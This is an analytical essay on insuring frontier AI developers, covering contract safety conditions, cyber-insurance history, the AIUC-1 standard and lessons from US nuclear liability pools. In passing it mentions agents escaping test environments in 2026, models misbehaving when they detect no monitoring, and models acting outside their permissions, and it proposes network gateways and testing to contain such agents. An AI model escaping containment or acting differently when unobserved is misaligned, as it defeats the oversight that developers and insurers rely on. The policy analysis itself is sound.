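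Pricing matters more for the start-up, especially when the insurer gets it wrong. A mandate to buy $2 billion of cover from an insurer that can't tell whether the start-up has the monitoring would cut the incentive from $17 million to $2 million.

The shutdown plan is also worth $19 million a year to the rich developer and nothing to its insurer, because the developer itself would bear losses between $20 billion and about $130 billion. For accidents of that size, liability backed by the developer's own assets creates an incentive for safety that insurance cannot.

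### Optimism, racing and shared reputation

These calculations assume that the developer knows the odds and acts on them. Trout doubts both assumptions, and he concluded, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the main reason to insure frontier developers. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident.

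Insurance can strengthen the incentive for safety most when founders underestimate the risk, as the earlier example showed. If the rich developer's founders put the chance of an incident at 2 percent instead of 10, they think the monitoring would save them $8 million a year. A $2 billion policy with a full discount would raise the expected saving to $24 million. Trout expects the founders most willing to race ahead to be those who most underestimate the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize.

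But the insurer corrects the founders' optimism only about losses below its limit. The founders think the shutdown plan is worth $4 million a year, although it would prevent $39 million of harm, and the insurer has no reason to change their minds.

Racing is harder for an insurer to correct. Competition already gives companies a reason to do some safety work, since a company that stopped its models from making things up would win customers. Research into rare catastrophes brings no such reward. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team studying how to control superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get higher priority. The survey measures opinion, and all of this evidence predates the events of 2026.

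Trout concedes that accurate premiums alone would not change the race between developers, because each would still face the same trade-off between safety and speed. To change it, an insurer would have to pay for safety research or refuse to cover developers that fell below a safety standard. That could set a minimum level of safety for the whole industry, but an insurer that pays at most $2 billion has little reason to base that minimum on preventing $200 billion accidents.

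Developers also share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry. Trout expects a comparable AI accident to hurt every developer, which tempts each one to spend less on safety and rely on the others to be careful. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge the risk and release something dangerous, even with good intentions. A liability insurer pays the accident's victims but not the rival developers that lose customers, so its premium doesn't cover those rivals' losses, however high the policy limit is.

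## Writing safety conditions that an insurer can enforce

An insurer that wants a developer to take a precaution has to require it in the contract and then check whether the developer complies. Cyber insurers have required precautions for years but have often been unable to check whether policyholders complied.

### Six ways to write one demand

An insurer that wants outside experts to test every new model before release could use one or more of six contract terms.

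| Contract term | What the developer agrees to | What a breach triggers | How the insurer would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in the application | "Outside experts test all our models" | The insurer can rescind the policy if the statement was false and it relied on it | Usually by investigating after a claim |
| Condition of cover | The policy covers only tested models | No payment for harm from an untested model | From the tester's report, or from its absence when someone claims |
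| Warranty | A promise to keep testing all year | Cover may stop until the developer complies, or the insurer may refuse a related claim | By audit or after a claim |
| Audit right | The insurer may inspect test records | Refusing access is itself a breach | At once |
| Premium credit | A lower price for testing every model | The developer loses or repays the discount | From the proof the developer must send to earn it |
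| Right to cancel | The insurer may leave if the developer releases an untested model | Cover ends after a notice period | From the public release or an audit |

The legal effect of these terms varies from place to place. English law once let an insurer avoid liability over any breach of warranty, even a trivial one. Since a 2015 reform, a breach normally suspends cover until the customer fixes it. Many American states let an insurer refuse a claim only if the breach affected the risk or contributed to the loss, and many restrict the reasons for cancelling a policy partway through.

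Refusing to pay a claim is a weak threat when accidents are rare. Suppose a developer has $500 million of cover and a 1 percent chance each year of an accident that would use all of it. Skipping the outside tests saves it $8 million a year. If the insurer checks only after an accident and always refuses to pay when the tests were skipped, skipping them costs the developer an average of $5 million a year, so it skips them. If the insurer instead audits during the year, has a 50 percent chance of catching the omission, and charges $20 million extra when it does, skipping costs at least $10 million on average, so the developer pays for the tests. Ben-Shahar and Logue's cheap method of investigating only after a claim therefore suits car insurance better than catastrophe cover.

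An insurer's refusal to pay a claim sometimes doesn't hurt the developer at all. A start-up with $1 billion that causes a $10 billion accident goes bankrupt with or without its $500 million of insurance, so only the victims lose when the insurer won't pay. A contract can protect victims by making the insurer pay them first and then recover the money from the developer, as some countries' rules for compulsory car insurance do. But the insurer can't recover much from a bankrupt company, so its main penalties have to be ones it can use before anyone gets hurt.

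### Four draft conditions for a frontier developer

The following terms are illustrations, and a lawyer would have to tighten each of them.

- At least 30 days before a new model goes to customers, or to staff for everyday work, a tester from a list agreed with the insurer examines it and sends the results straight to the insurer.
- The developer keeps its model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, only on listed systems. Every account that can read them needs a second proof of identity, and once a year a hired team tries to steal them.
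- The developer tells the insurer within 72 hours if a model acts outside its permissions or someone defeats a safeguard against severe misuse, even if nobody came to harm.
- Agents under test can reach the internet only through a gateway that allows listed addresses and records every attempt to reach others.

| Condition | Can the insurer observe it? | Can it verify it? | Can it act during the policy year? |
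|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Yes for public releases, less easily for internal use | Partly, because a tester can miss dangers | Yes, by withholding cover for the new model |
| Security of weights | Partly, through access logs | Partly, because a failed theft shows only that one team failed | Yes for a weak account, but too late after a theft |
| Incident reporting | No, because silence may mean no incidents or no reports | Partly, by sampling logs | Only once it learns of the incident |
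| Limits on network access | Yes, continuously | Yes, by planting an agent that tries a forbidden address | Yes, because the gateway can shut automatically |

A developer could satisfy the testing condition by commissioning a test and ignoring the results. The insurer and developer should agree beforehand which results require more safeguards, and the insurer should cover the new model only once any required safeguards are in place. The insurer then has some influence when the developer wants to launch, and doesn't have to cancel cover for older models that people already use. The insurer also needs a digital fingerprint of the tested model, so that the developer can't change the model after the test and release it under the same name.

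Sending the results directly to the insurer matters because outsiders can see little of how AI developers handle safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many developers reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for anyone to verify their claims.

The condition on the weights has to cover the whole system, so the draft says "every account that can read them". A company that requires a second proof of identity on most accounts but has forgotten some old ones can truthfully answer yes when an insurer asks whether it requires one. Even perfect compliance would not prove that the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service, which may have more skilled attackers than any team the developer can hire.

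Incident reporting is the hardest of the four to enforce, since the insurer depends on the developer to reveal its own failures. If every report raises the premium or gives the insurer grounds to refuse a claim, staff will learn not to file them. The policy should promise that a prompt report will do neither, and penalize the developer only for hiding incidents. The insurer could also demand copies of whatever the developer sends to governments. California's S.B. 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards to the state. But Schwarcz and Wolff note that it caps financial penalties at $1 million even for major incidents, such as those that kill more than 50 people. An insurer could write a much larger surcharge into its contract.

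The network condition is the easiest to check, and the agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 show why an insurer would want it. However, a gateway doesn't record traffic that leaves by another route, so the insurer should pay someone to look for other routes. The condition also can't apply to most agents that customers use, because many of them need the open internet to do their work.

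### What cyber insurers asked for

*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) makes the most detailed case against relying on such conditions. It begins in 2002, when thieves took information about thousands of state employees from a Californian government data centre. California then passed the first American law requiring companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal information. People who learned of a theft could sue, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study found that a company's legal costs after a breach averaged $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying people.

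In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand this market. The hope was that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for them and revise their requirements every year, much faster than a government could. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers never identified a set of best practices or spread them through discounts.

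Cyber insurers asked companies dozens of questions, including whether they encrypted their data, used multi-factor authentication, updated their software regularly and had a plan for responding to attacks. Some made particular controls a condition of cover. But insurers could seldom check that a control worked all year, and a control such as encryption protects very little if a company implements it badly.

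The lawyers were reluctant to record a victim's safeguards, which left gaps in the claim files, so insurers couldn't reliably learn from their own claims which controls worked. They therefore required common controls such as firewalls without good evidence about which ones mattered most.

Some insurers worked with technology companies to assess customers' security, but Schwarcz and Wolff report that many still rely on questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients. When ransomware claims surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

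Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do worse. A company hit by malware may never learn that an AI model wrote it, so claims data will miss part of the harm. Few insurers employ people who could audit a frontier model. AI losses also fall under several kinds of policy, so each underwriting team has less chance to build expertise. Beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming, experts don't agree on how to make these systems safe. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. For other risks, they think insurers may demand "symbolic safeguards" that help a company in court without making its AI safer.

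They would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and undergo early tests and audits. The United States waited until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, and they don't want it to repeat that delay with AI.

Their history of cyber insurance is persuasive, but some of their evidence about AI supports a different conclusion. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of companies had a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked access controls for their AI systems. An insurer doesn't need a scientific consensus on AI safety to require access controls. The comparison with cyber insurance also assumes that insurers will have thousands of customers whom they can't afford to inspect. An insurer can't spend $50,000 inspecting a business that pays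 a $10,000 premium. But at the rates insurers have mentioned to Trout, a developer would pay $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of catastrophe cover, and a $2 million inspection would use roughly a tenth of the premium.

### Trout's replies

Trout, who works for the AI insurance company AIUC, accepts that insurers will struggle to price the risk of each developer's technology accurately. He argues that they can instead make cover conditional on good practice, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. For AI, he suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read.

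An insurer needs to know less to require a safeguard than to set a fair discount for it. The insurer needs only to believe that the safeguard is worth having, without estimating how much it reduces expected losses. But the insurer still has to check that the safeguard is in place and works, the task at which Schwarcz and Wolff found cyber insurers weakest.

Trout answers that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying only on annual questionnaires, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the necessary information. They have also agreed on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). Riedenstein similarly credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard in industry. Customers and regulators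 wanted it too, however, and neither Trout nor Riedenstein shows how much of its spread came from insurance.

Some of this could carry over to AI. Trout notes that red teaming a live AI system is cheap, at least compared with stress-testing a nuclear plant, and an insurer can attack a public chatbot at any time. It can't test an experimental model inside a developer's data centre unless the contract gives it access. A scan can also find an open network port far more easily than a model's tendency to misbehave when it detects no sign of monitoring.

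His other reply, that even crude premiums discourage developers from deploying too widely, is weak for the largest developers. Even at 10 percent of the limit, the premium for a $2 billion policy would be $200 million, or about 0.3 percent of revenue for a company with Anthropic's revenue of more than $65 billion a year. If the company doubled its business and its premium doubled too, the extra cost would barely affect its plans. The same policy would cost a developer with $100 million in revenue twice its revenue. Crude pricing could therefore stop small developers while hardly slowing the ones with the most capable models.

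The two sides agree about reporting. Trout says breach-notification laws have made it harder for companies and their insurers to hide damaging incidents, and he calls S.B. 53 a step in the right direction.

### AIUC-1 and other standards

An insurer can require customers to meet a published standard instead of writing its own conditions. AIUC's standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Accredited outside firms such as Schellman audit companies against it.

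Trout and colleagues want such standards to set the minimum that a company must meet to get insurance. An audit report would shorten underwriting, and the standard's requirements would give the insurer something definite to check after a claim. For example, a standard can require customers to keep logs that show where a failure began. Without those logs, an insurer can't apply an exclusion for losses caused by a failure at the model provider.

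One model for safety conditions that insurers can enforce is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers helped found in 1894 to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. It tested products and put its mark on those that passed. Insurers came to treat the mark as a test of insurability, and legislators later wrote it into law. A toaster is much easier to certify than an AI model, though, because it doesn't change after the test and can start a fire in only a limited number of ways.

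Auditors vary in quality as well. By some estimates, more than 500 companies in Britain sell AI assurance services, but Trout and colleagues say that few if any are certified by the national accreditation body. They also say that these companies don't lose enough money when their assessments prove wrong, whereas an insurer does. That argument applies to AIUC only to the extent that it shares in the losses on the policies it sells.

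AIUC-1 mainly reaches companies that build or sell agents, often using someone else's model. Such a company can restrict what its agent does and test its answers, but it can't control how the model's developer trains new models or guards the weights. A frontier developer could seek certification for its own agent, but the certificate would provide little information about its unreleased models. The blueprint by Trout and colleagues also deals mostly with businesses downstream of the model developers, and it leaves catastrophes to other institutions, including a possible mutual.

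Frontier developers can be certified under other standards. Anthropic, for example, was certified in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor can use it to confirm that a developer has procedures for assessing risks and follows them, but it has no rule on how hard a model's weights must be to steal or which test results should stop a release. For now, insurers would have to write conditions like the four above themselves.

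### How a condition becomes common to all developers

One insurer's demand can spread through a tower of policies. The insurer at the bottom usually negotiates the wording, and those above it adopt most of the same terms. If the first insurer in the $80 million tower described earlier required independent testing, the other two insurers' policies would probably include the same condition. But this affects only one developer unless the same insurer also leads the towers of rival developers.

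A reinsurer can reach more of the market than a single insurer. If it refuses to reinsure any policy for a developer that lacks independent testing, every insurer that depends on it has to require that testing too. Trout and colleagues urge reinsurers to encourage insurers to recognise good standards, possibly as a minimum condition for cover. They say reinsurers choose to tolerate careless underwriting, which lets insurers compete by loosening their safety requirements.

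A shared standard works without a dominant insurer or reinsurer, but insurers that agree on one may violate antitrust law. In the United States, the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurance from much federal antitrust law, though Trout notes that it doesn't protect boycotts. A joint refusal to cover any developer that failed a test might look like a boycott. A safer approach would be for an independent body to publish the standard and for each insurer to decide separately whether to require it.

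Insurers can also pool their claims to learn which conditions are worth imposing. Malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists did this after premiums rose in the 1970s. Their Closed Claims Project used confidential claims data to develop safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000. Trout and colleagues report that many experts regard the project as a major reason, although other medical advances must have contributed. The project solved the problem that Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance, but it had thousands of injuries to learn from. Frontier developers would have to pool data on near misses instead, so the incident-reporting condition is more valuable than it first appears.

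A common standard could also keep safety requirements low. In negligence cases, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do. An insurer that covers most developers may therefore bring the worst ones up to the usual practice but resist improving that practice, because a higher standard would make its other customers look careless. Trout sees this as one reason to prefer strict liability, under which a developer owes damages regardless of what its rivals do.

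### How conditions unravel

If one insurer demands the four conditions above and a rival offers the same cover after a two-page questionnaire, the developer's broker will recommend the rival unless the stricter insurer is much cheaper. Trout expects this pressure to be strongest in a soft market, when insurers have plenty of capital and compete by cutting prices. Insurers can insist on more when capital is scarce, so a developer might accept an audit one year and find an insurer that doesn't require one the next.

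Brokers can organise this pressure on a large scale. Hindustan Times reported that Marsh threatened to steer clients away from insurers that exclude AI. That threat was about exclusions, but a broker can use the same tactic against insurers that impose unwelcome safety conditions.

Safety work can also benefit an insurer's competitors. If an insurer spends $5 million helping a developer fix its test environment, the developer becomes a better risk for every insurer. A rival that spent nothing can then offer the developer a lower premium. Consistent with this, Trout cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. Insurers also have a legal reason for caution, since courts have sometimes held them liable for safety work they took on for a customer and did badly.

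A developer with more than $100 billion in cash can go uninsured or use a captive (an insurer it owns), so its managers have little reason to accept an intrusive audit for $300 million of cover.

Even an insurer with no rivals may be reluctant to enforce its own terms. If five developers each pay it $30 million a year, cancelling one policy costs it a fifth of that income, while overlooking a breach probably costs it nothing that year. An underwriter whose bonus depends on annual premiums will be tempted to grant another extension. To counter this, a reinsurer could require the insurer to report every waiver, and the insurer could leave decisions about waivers to people who don't sell policies.

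### Denying executives their own cover

Shortly after several large AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal safety controls, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House AI task force, suggested in 2026 that insurance could put pressure on developers' leaders. According to Hindustan Times, he said in a social-media post that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety issue reported internally under the agreement to deny directors' and officers' cover.

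This could work because directors' insurers commonly ask applicants whether they know of any problem that might lead to a claim, and an internal report would show that they knew of one. The threat of losing this insurance could also matter at a company too rich to care about its own liability insurance, since the company's $100 billion doesn't belong to its directors. But companies normally pay their directors' legal costs, so directors would need the insurance most if the company went bankrupt or the law stopped it from paying.

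Executives may protect themselves by making sure nobody reports anything in writing. An insurer could reduce this risk by denying cover to leaders who received a warning and failed to act within a set time, while promising cover to those who investigated it. The policy should also treat directors separately, so that the others keep their cover if one stays silent. No directors' policy, however, would compensate people harmed by a model.

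### Signs of a paper-only regime

A developer can gain from insurance even if nobody enforces the conditions. Hindustan Times reports that specialty policies help major AI companies reassure nervous regulators and investors, because even a small policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk. Anyone judging an insurance scheme should therefore look for signs that the outsider did very little.

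- The conditions require documents, such as a written security policy, and never mention how the developer's systems must behave.
- The insurer sees only summaries that the developer wrote. It has an audit right and has never used it.
- The developer chooses and pays its auditor, and no company has ever failed an audit.
- Careful and careless developers of the same size pay the same premium.
- The insurer has never delayed cover for a new model, charged more after a breach or refused to renew a policy.
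- Lawyers control every incident investigation, and the underwriters don't see the findings.
- The conditions are the same as two years ago, although the models can do much more.
- The policy limit is so small that a proper inspection would cost more than the premium.

If an insurer has imposed no penalties, every developer may have complied, or the insurer may not be enforcing its conditions. To find out which, a regulator could ask the insurer for examples of changes a developer made because of the policy, such as postponing a release or closing an account. An insurer that enforces its conditions should have several.

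## What the nuclear liability pools achieved

For decades, American nuclear power plants have bought their liability insurance from a single pool of insurers, so an owner can't escape an inspection by switching to a less strict insurer. Federal law also requires every large plant to carry this insurance. Trout calls this arrangement a successful precedent for AI. The pool certainly created insurance where almost none had existed, but it is much harder to show that it made reactors safer.

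### Why utilities could not buy cover

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but few wanted to take the risk. The lack of insurance deterred them, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A major accident was unlikely but could have cost far more than any policy would pay, and insurers had no past claims to help them estimate the odds.

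Insurers responded in 1956 by forming a pool. Each company took a share of every policy and owed only that share, even if another member failed to pay. Together they offered $60 million of cover, when no other American industry had ever obtained more than $15 million. This still wasn't enough for the power companies or their equipment suppliers, who told Congress they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless the law limited their liability.

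The Price-Anderson Act became law on September 2, 1957. It required reactor owners to show they could pay claims, which they have always done by buying insurance. Insurers covered the first $60 million, and the government promised to pay the next $500 million. The Act capped everyone's combined liability for one accident at $560 million, or about $5 billion in 2019 dollars.

The operator's policy also covers anyone else who may have helped cause an accident, such as the company that built the reactor. This arrangement, called channelling, puts all claims on one policy. Without it, every supplier would have wanted its own cover. Insurers could then have owed money on many policies for the same accident, so they would have offered less on each. An insurer that covers both an AI developer and thousands of its customers faces the same problem today.

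A 1966 amendment let victims of a severe accident win compensation without proving that anyone had been careless. They had to prove only that radioactive material had caused them a loss of a certain size.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with money from the industry by requiring each reactor owner to contribute after an accident at any large reactor in the country. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, the industry's share passed $560 million, and the government's promise lapsed for reactors of that size. Arceneaux and colleagues say that the Act had cost the public almost nothing.

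### Who pays today

The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | How much |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers' pool, American Nuclear Insurers | $500 million per site |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge on the second layer | The same owners, if claims may exceed both layers | Up to 5 percent more, or about $750 million in total |
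| Above that | Nobody has agreed to pay | Congress decides |

Payments in the second layer are retrospective premiums, which owners owe only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes this layer as a self-insurance system run by the industry. The layer supplies nearly all of the roughly $16.3 billion, and insurers supply about 3 percent.

Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage that the Act covers. American Nuclear Insurers pays the first $500 million. The other $9.5 billion is divided among 95 reactors, at $100 million each. Once payments pass 15 percent of the funds, a federal court has to approve a plan for distributing the money so that early claimants don't use it all up.

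The owners don't have to pay their $100 million at once. The law limits each reactor's annual payments, and the limit rises with inflation. In 2020 it was about $20.5 million, so victims might wait four or five years for the last of the money.

If the accident causes $50 billion of damage instead, the two layers and the surcharge cover only $16.3 billion. Payment of the remaining $33.7 billion depends on Congress, which in 1988 made "full and prompt compensation" its goal. But the Congressional Research Service (2018) points out that Congress would have to approve the payments and that the Act doesn't specify a source of money for them.

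The second layer also depends on whether the owners can pay. Arceneaux and colleagues estimated that a selection of power companies could afford yearly payments of $20 million to $50 million per reactor. Above that, smaller companies and those with several reactors might default. The pool has agreed to advance up to $30 million to cover missing payments after one accident, less than a fifth of what an owner can owe for a single reactor.

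The retrospective premium does little to make an operator more careful about its own plant. In the $10 billion accident, the operator at fault pays the same $100 million per reactor as everyone else. A safeguard that halved the damage would have saved the public $5 billion but the operator only about $53 million. The scheme gives owners a much stronger reason to worry about one another's plants, and they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations partly to inspect those plants.

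### How insurers inspect and price a reactor

American Nuclear Insurers is a joint underwriting association in which 23 insurance companies shared the risk in 2019. It bases premiums on a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Arceneaux and colleagues report that size and location usually affect the premium most. A large reactor near a city costs more to insure than a small one in the countryside. This is fair, but the owner of an existing plant can't reduce that part of the premium by being careful.

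The pool's own engineers also inspect plants. They use their findings to set an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium, and they share their reports and recommendations with the owner. Trout argues that a pool can give such advice freely when it has no competitors who could profit from it.

In a 2022 study cited by Trout, J. E. Gudgel found that the insurers' rating correlated with the NRC's reports on the same plants and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. This suggests that the insurers can tell better plants from worse ones. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers often could not make this kind of distinction among the companies they insured.

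The match with the NRC's reports is weaker evidence than it seems. The pool counts a plant's record with regulators as part of its operating history, so the two ratings share some evidence and will tend to agree. The match with the institute's index is better evidence, since the institute usually keeps that index private. Neither match shows whether the insurers' inspections made any plant safer.

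The surcharge is unlikely to have had much effect by itself. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. The owner of a large reactor can sell about that much electricity in a day or so, which means a doubled premium would cost the owner roughly as much as one extra day of repairs. If the inspections changed how owners ran their plants, it was probably through the engineers' advice.

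The pool also deals with the lack of claims data in an unusual way. It puts about 75 percent of each premium into a reserve that can be used only for claims and related costs. After ten years it refunds part of that money, with the amount depending on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 owners got back $53 million, or 92 percent of what they had paid into the reserve in 2008. For all the premiums paid from 1957 to 2008, the figure is 62 percent.

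A refund plan lets insurers charge for the worst case and return some of the money if it never happens. This would suit AI insurance, where much of a premium may reflect uncertainty about the risk. But the refund rewards a plant owner mostly for the whole industry's good luck and only slightly for its own care.

### One accident in 400 reactor years

Trout's best evidence that the insurers understood nuclear risk comes from their prices. He cites a 1981 study by P. L. Chernick and colleagues, which used premiums to work out how often insurers expected an accident serious enough to damage a reactor's core. They expected one about every 400 reactor years (a reactor year is one reactor operating for one year). In 1975, the government's Rasmussen Report had estimated one every 20,000 reactor years. A fleet of 80 reactors would have such an accident about every five years at the insurers' rate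 and every 250 years at the government's.

A 1992 study used actual accidents to estimate the risk. According to Trout, it showed that the insurers' estimates had been more accurate than the government's.

However, a premium is a poor guide to the losses an insurer expects, as the earlier example of a $1 billion policy showed. The 2025 nuclear premium of $1.1 million for $500 million of cover is one 455th of the limit, but it also pays for capital and expenses, and the pool may refund most of it. Owners eventually got back 70 percent of their total premiums for 2008. A refund of that size would reduce the 2025 premium to about one 1,500th of the limit.

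If Chernick and colleagues did not allow for refunds and other costs, the insurers expected accidents less often than once in 400 reactor years. But many claims cost less than the full limit, which would raise the estimated frequency.

The record since 1979 doesn't fit the figure of 1 in 400 well either. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor years since Three Mile Island without another accident that damaged a core. At the insurers' supposed rate, there would have been about ten. Reactors became safer after 1979, so the insurers may have been right about the plants they covered then. The government's figure may be closer for today's plants, but 4,000 reactor years are too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 20,000.

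The insurers were right to doubt an official model based on little experience. But they may have charged extra because they were unsure, as insurers generally do, rather than because they knew something the government's engineers had missed. An AI insurer that charged a high premium for the same reason might also turn out to be right without being able to tell which developer was more dangerous.

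### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The pool has faced only one major accident. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failures and operator mistakes. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children who lived nearby to leave. Insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours and gave families money for food and lodging. They asked families to return what they didn't need, and the NRC records that people sent back several thousand dollars.

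The insurers later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over the area's economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The accident cost the pool a total of about $71 million, of which $42 million went to claimants and $29 million to legal and other expenses. This was below the policy's $140 million limit, so the other reactor owners did not have to contribute.

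Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times the total liability claims. Liability insurance does not cover damage to the owner's own plant. The NRC later required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance at each site. They buy it from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer.

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan caused far more damage. Arceneaux and colleagues put it at more than $200 billion, including decontamination, replacement electricity and harm to Japan's reputation. Much of this would never become a legal claim. To fund compensation, the Japanese government backed a new institution with bonds worth up to 5 trillion yen, or about $60 billion, and other nuclear companies also contributed.

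| | Three Mile Island | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Money for victims | $71 million paid, including legal costs | About $60 billion in government bonds made available |
| Main source | The insurers' pool | The Japanese state |
| Limit on the operator's liability | $560 million | None |

The $60 billion is what Japan made available soon after the accident, not what victims eventually received. It is still more than 800 times the cost of the Three Mile Island claims and nearly four times the most the American scheme could raise today. The prompt payments in Pennsylvania are good evidence that the pool can handle a $71 million accident, but little evidence of how it would handle one that costs $60 billion.

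TEPCO, the operator of Fukushima, agreed to pay compensation without an upper limit, but victims still needed the state's help. Removing the American liability cap would let victims collect more only from an owner that still had money.

### The case against

The Clamshell Alliance, an anti-nuclear campaign group, calls the cap "clearly a subsidy" on its page *Inadequate Accident Insurance*. If an accident costs more than the scheme can pay, taxpayers or victims bear the rest, and the owners never pay a premium for that risk.

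The size of the subsidy depends almost entirely on how likely the worst accidents are. Arceneaux and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates of what their most severe accidents would cost the surrounding area. These ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, and the highest estimate exceeds the scheme's funds by about $40.5 billion. The table shows the average annual cost of that excess under the two estimates of how often a core is damaged.

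| Share of core-damage accidents that cost $56.8 billion | One in 20,000 reactor years | One in 400 reactor years |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | $2 million per reactor | $101 million per reactor |
| One in ten | $200,000 per reactor | $10 million per reactor |

These are rough illustrations that leave out losses between $16.3 billion and $56.8 billion, but the estimated subsidy ranges from a fifth of the $1.1 million premium to about 90 times as much. The subsidy hardly matters at the low end, but at the high end reactors might not be worth running if their owners had to pay for it. No American accident has yet tested the cap, so the claim that the Act has cost the public almost nothing doesn't show that the subsidy is small. Insurers could have made the same claim about free terrorism cover just before the September 11 attacks.

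Another criticism is that the insurers' contribution has not kept up with inflation. Their 1957 limit of $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the $450 million limit they adopted in 2017. The required cover rose again in January 2024, to $500 million, according to the American Nuclear Society. That is roughly $410 million in 2019 dollars.

Insurers could probably offer more coverage. In 2019 the pool's members had a combined surplus of over $300 billion, so a $450 million policy put about 0.15 percent of it at risk. The Act requires reactor owners to buy the most liability insurance available on reasonable terms, so in practice the insurers decide the amount. If a law relied on AI insurers to raise their limits as they learned more, the increases could take a long time.

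The share of the risk that the pool's members keep instead of passing to reinsurers rose from 31 percent in 1998 to 66 percent in 2019. Trout sees this as a sign of growing confidence. But the membership also fell from 58 companies to 23. Several left after the September 11 attacks because the policies cover terrorism, and another left after Fukushima. Some of the increase may therefore show only that the companies most comfortable with nuclear risk stayed.

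The pool kept selling cover when other insurers stopped. It raised its limit after Three Mile Island and kept the nuclear liability market stable in the mid-1980s, when many American businesses couldn't buy liability insurance at almost any price. After the September 11 attacks it raised the limit from $200 million to $300 million, though the government now reinsures its terrorism risk. Arceneaux and colleagues relied on the pool itself for much of their account of the market, but the policy limits are publicly documented.

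The most serious objection to crediting the pools with better reactor safety is that the NRC could account for most of the improvement since 1979. It licenses and inspects every reactor and can order changes. After Fukushima, it ordered American plants to prepare for floods, earthquakes and a total loss of power. Plants installed backup equipment, and the industry opened two centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, that can send more in an emergency.

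The pool's members followed the news from Fukushima closely, but the accident did not change the premiums they charged. Nineteen of the 31 American boiling-water reactors had the same reactor and containment designs as the damaged units in Japan. If insurers were using premiums to regulate safety, one might expect the owners of those 19 to have paid more until they made improvements. The insurers may have thought their premiums were already high enough, or they may have left the matter to the regulator, the NRC, which issued the orders to make plants safer.

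### How far AI models resemble reactors

Insurers could copy the pool's financial methods without knowing much about AI. They could split a large policy among themselves, cover a developer's suppliers under it and refund unused premiums after some years. It is less certain that they could judge AI risk as well as the pool judges nuclear risk, or that their customers could afford a second layer of coverage as large as the nuclear industry's.

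After a nuclear accident, 95 reactors would split a $15 billion bill, so each would owe about $158 million. If five frontier AI developers had to raise the same amount, each would owe $3 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its cash, but a company such as Mistral could not. If the developer that caused the accident went bankrupt, the other four would each owe $3.75 billion, whereas losing one of 95 reactors would hardly change the others' shares.

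Insurers also learn about risk slowly when an industry is small. American reactors add more than 90 reactor years of experience each year, while five AI developers add only five developer years. Insurers can count models, servers or conversations instead, but those that share the same weights do not fail independently.

The harm a reactor can do is physically limited because it contains a known amount of radioactive fuel and stays where its owner built it. Insurers can therefore count the people and buildings within a given distance and estimate what an accident would cost. The highest of the owners' estimates was about nine times the lowest, which is a wide range but narrow compared with the range for AI. An AI model can do harm anywhere it has users, and someone who steals it can run copies in another country.

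A meltdown also ruins the operator's own plant, which gives the operator a strong reason to prevent accidents even if no one sues. At Three Mile Island, the damage to the owner's property was far greater than the harm to the neighbours. An AI developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid may still have a working model to sell afterwards, so liability and insurance would have to supply an incentive that reactor owners already have.

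A typical American reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so the pool can compare a plant's operating record with those of similar plants. A rating for an AI developer would go out of date much faster.

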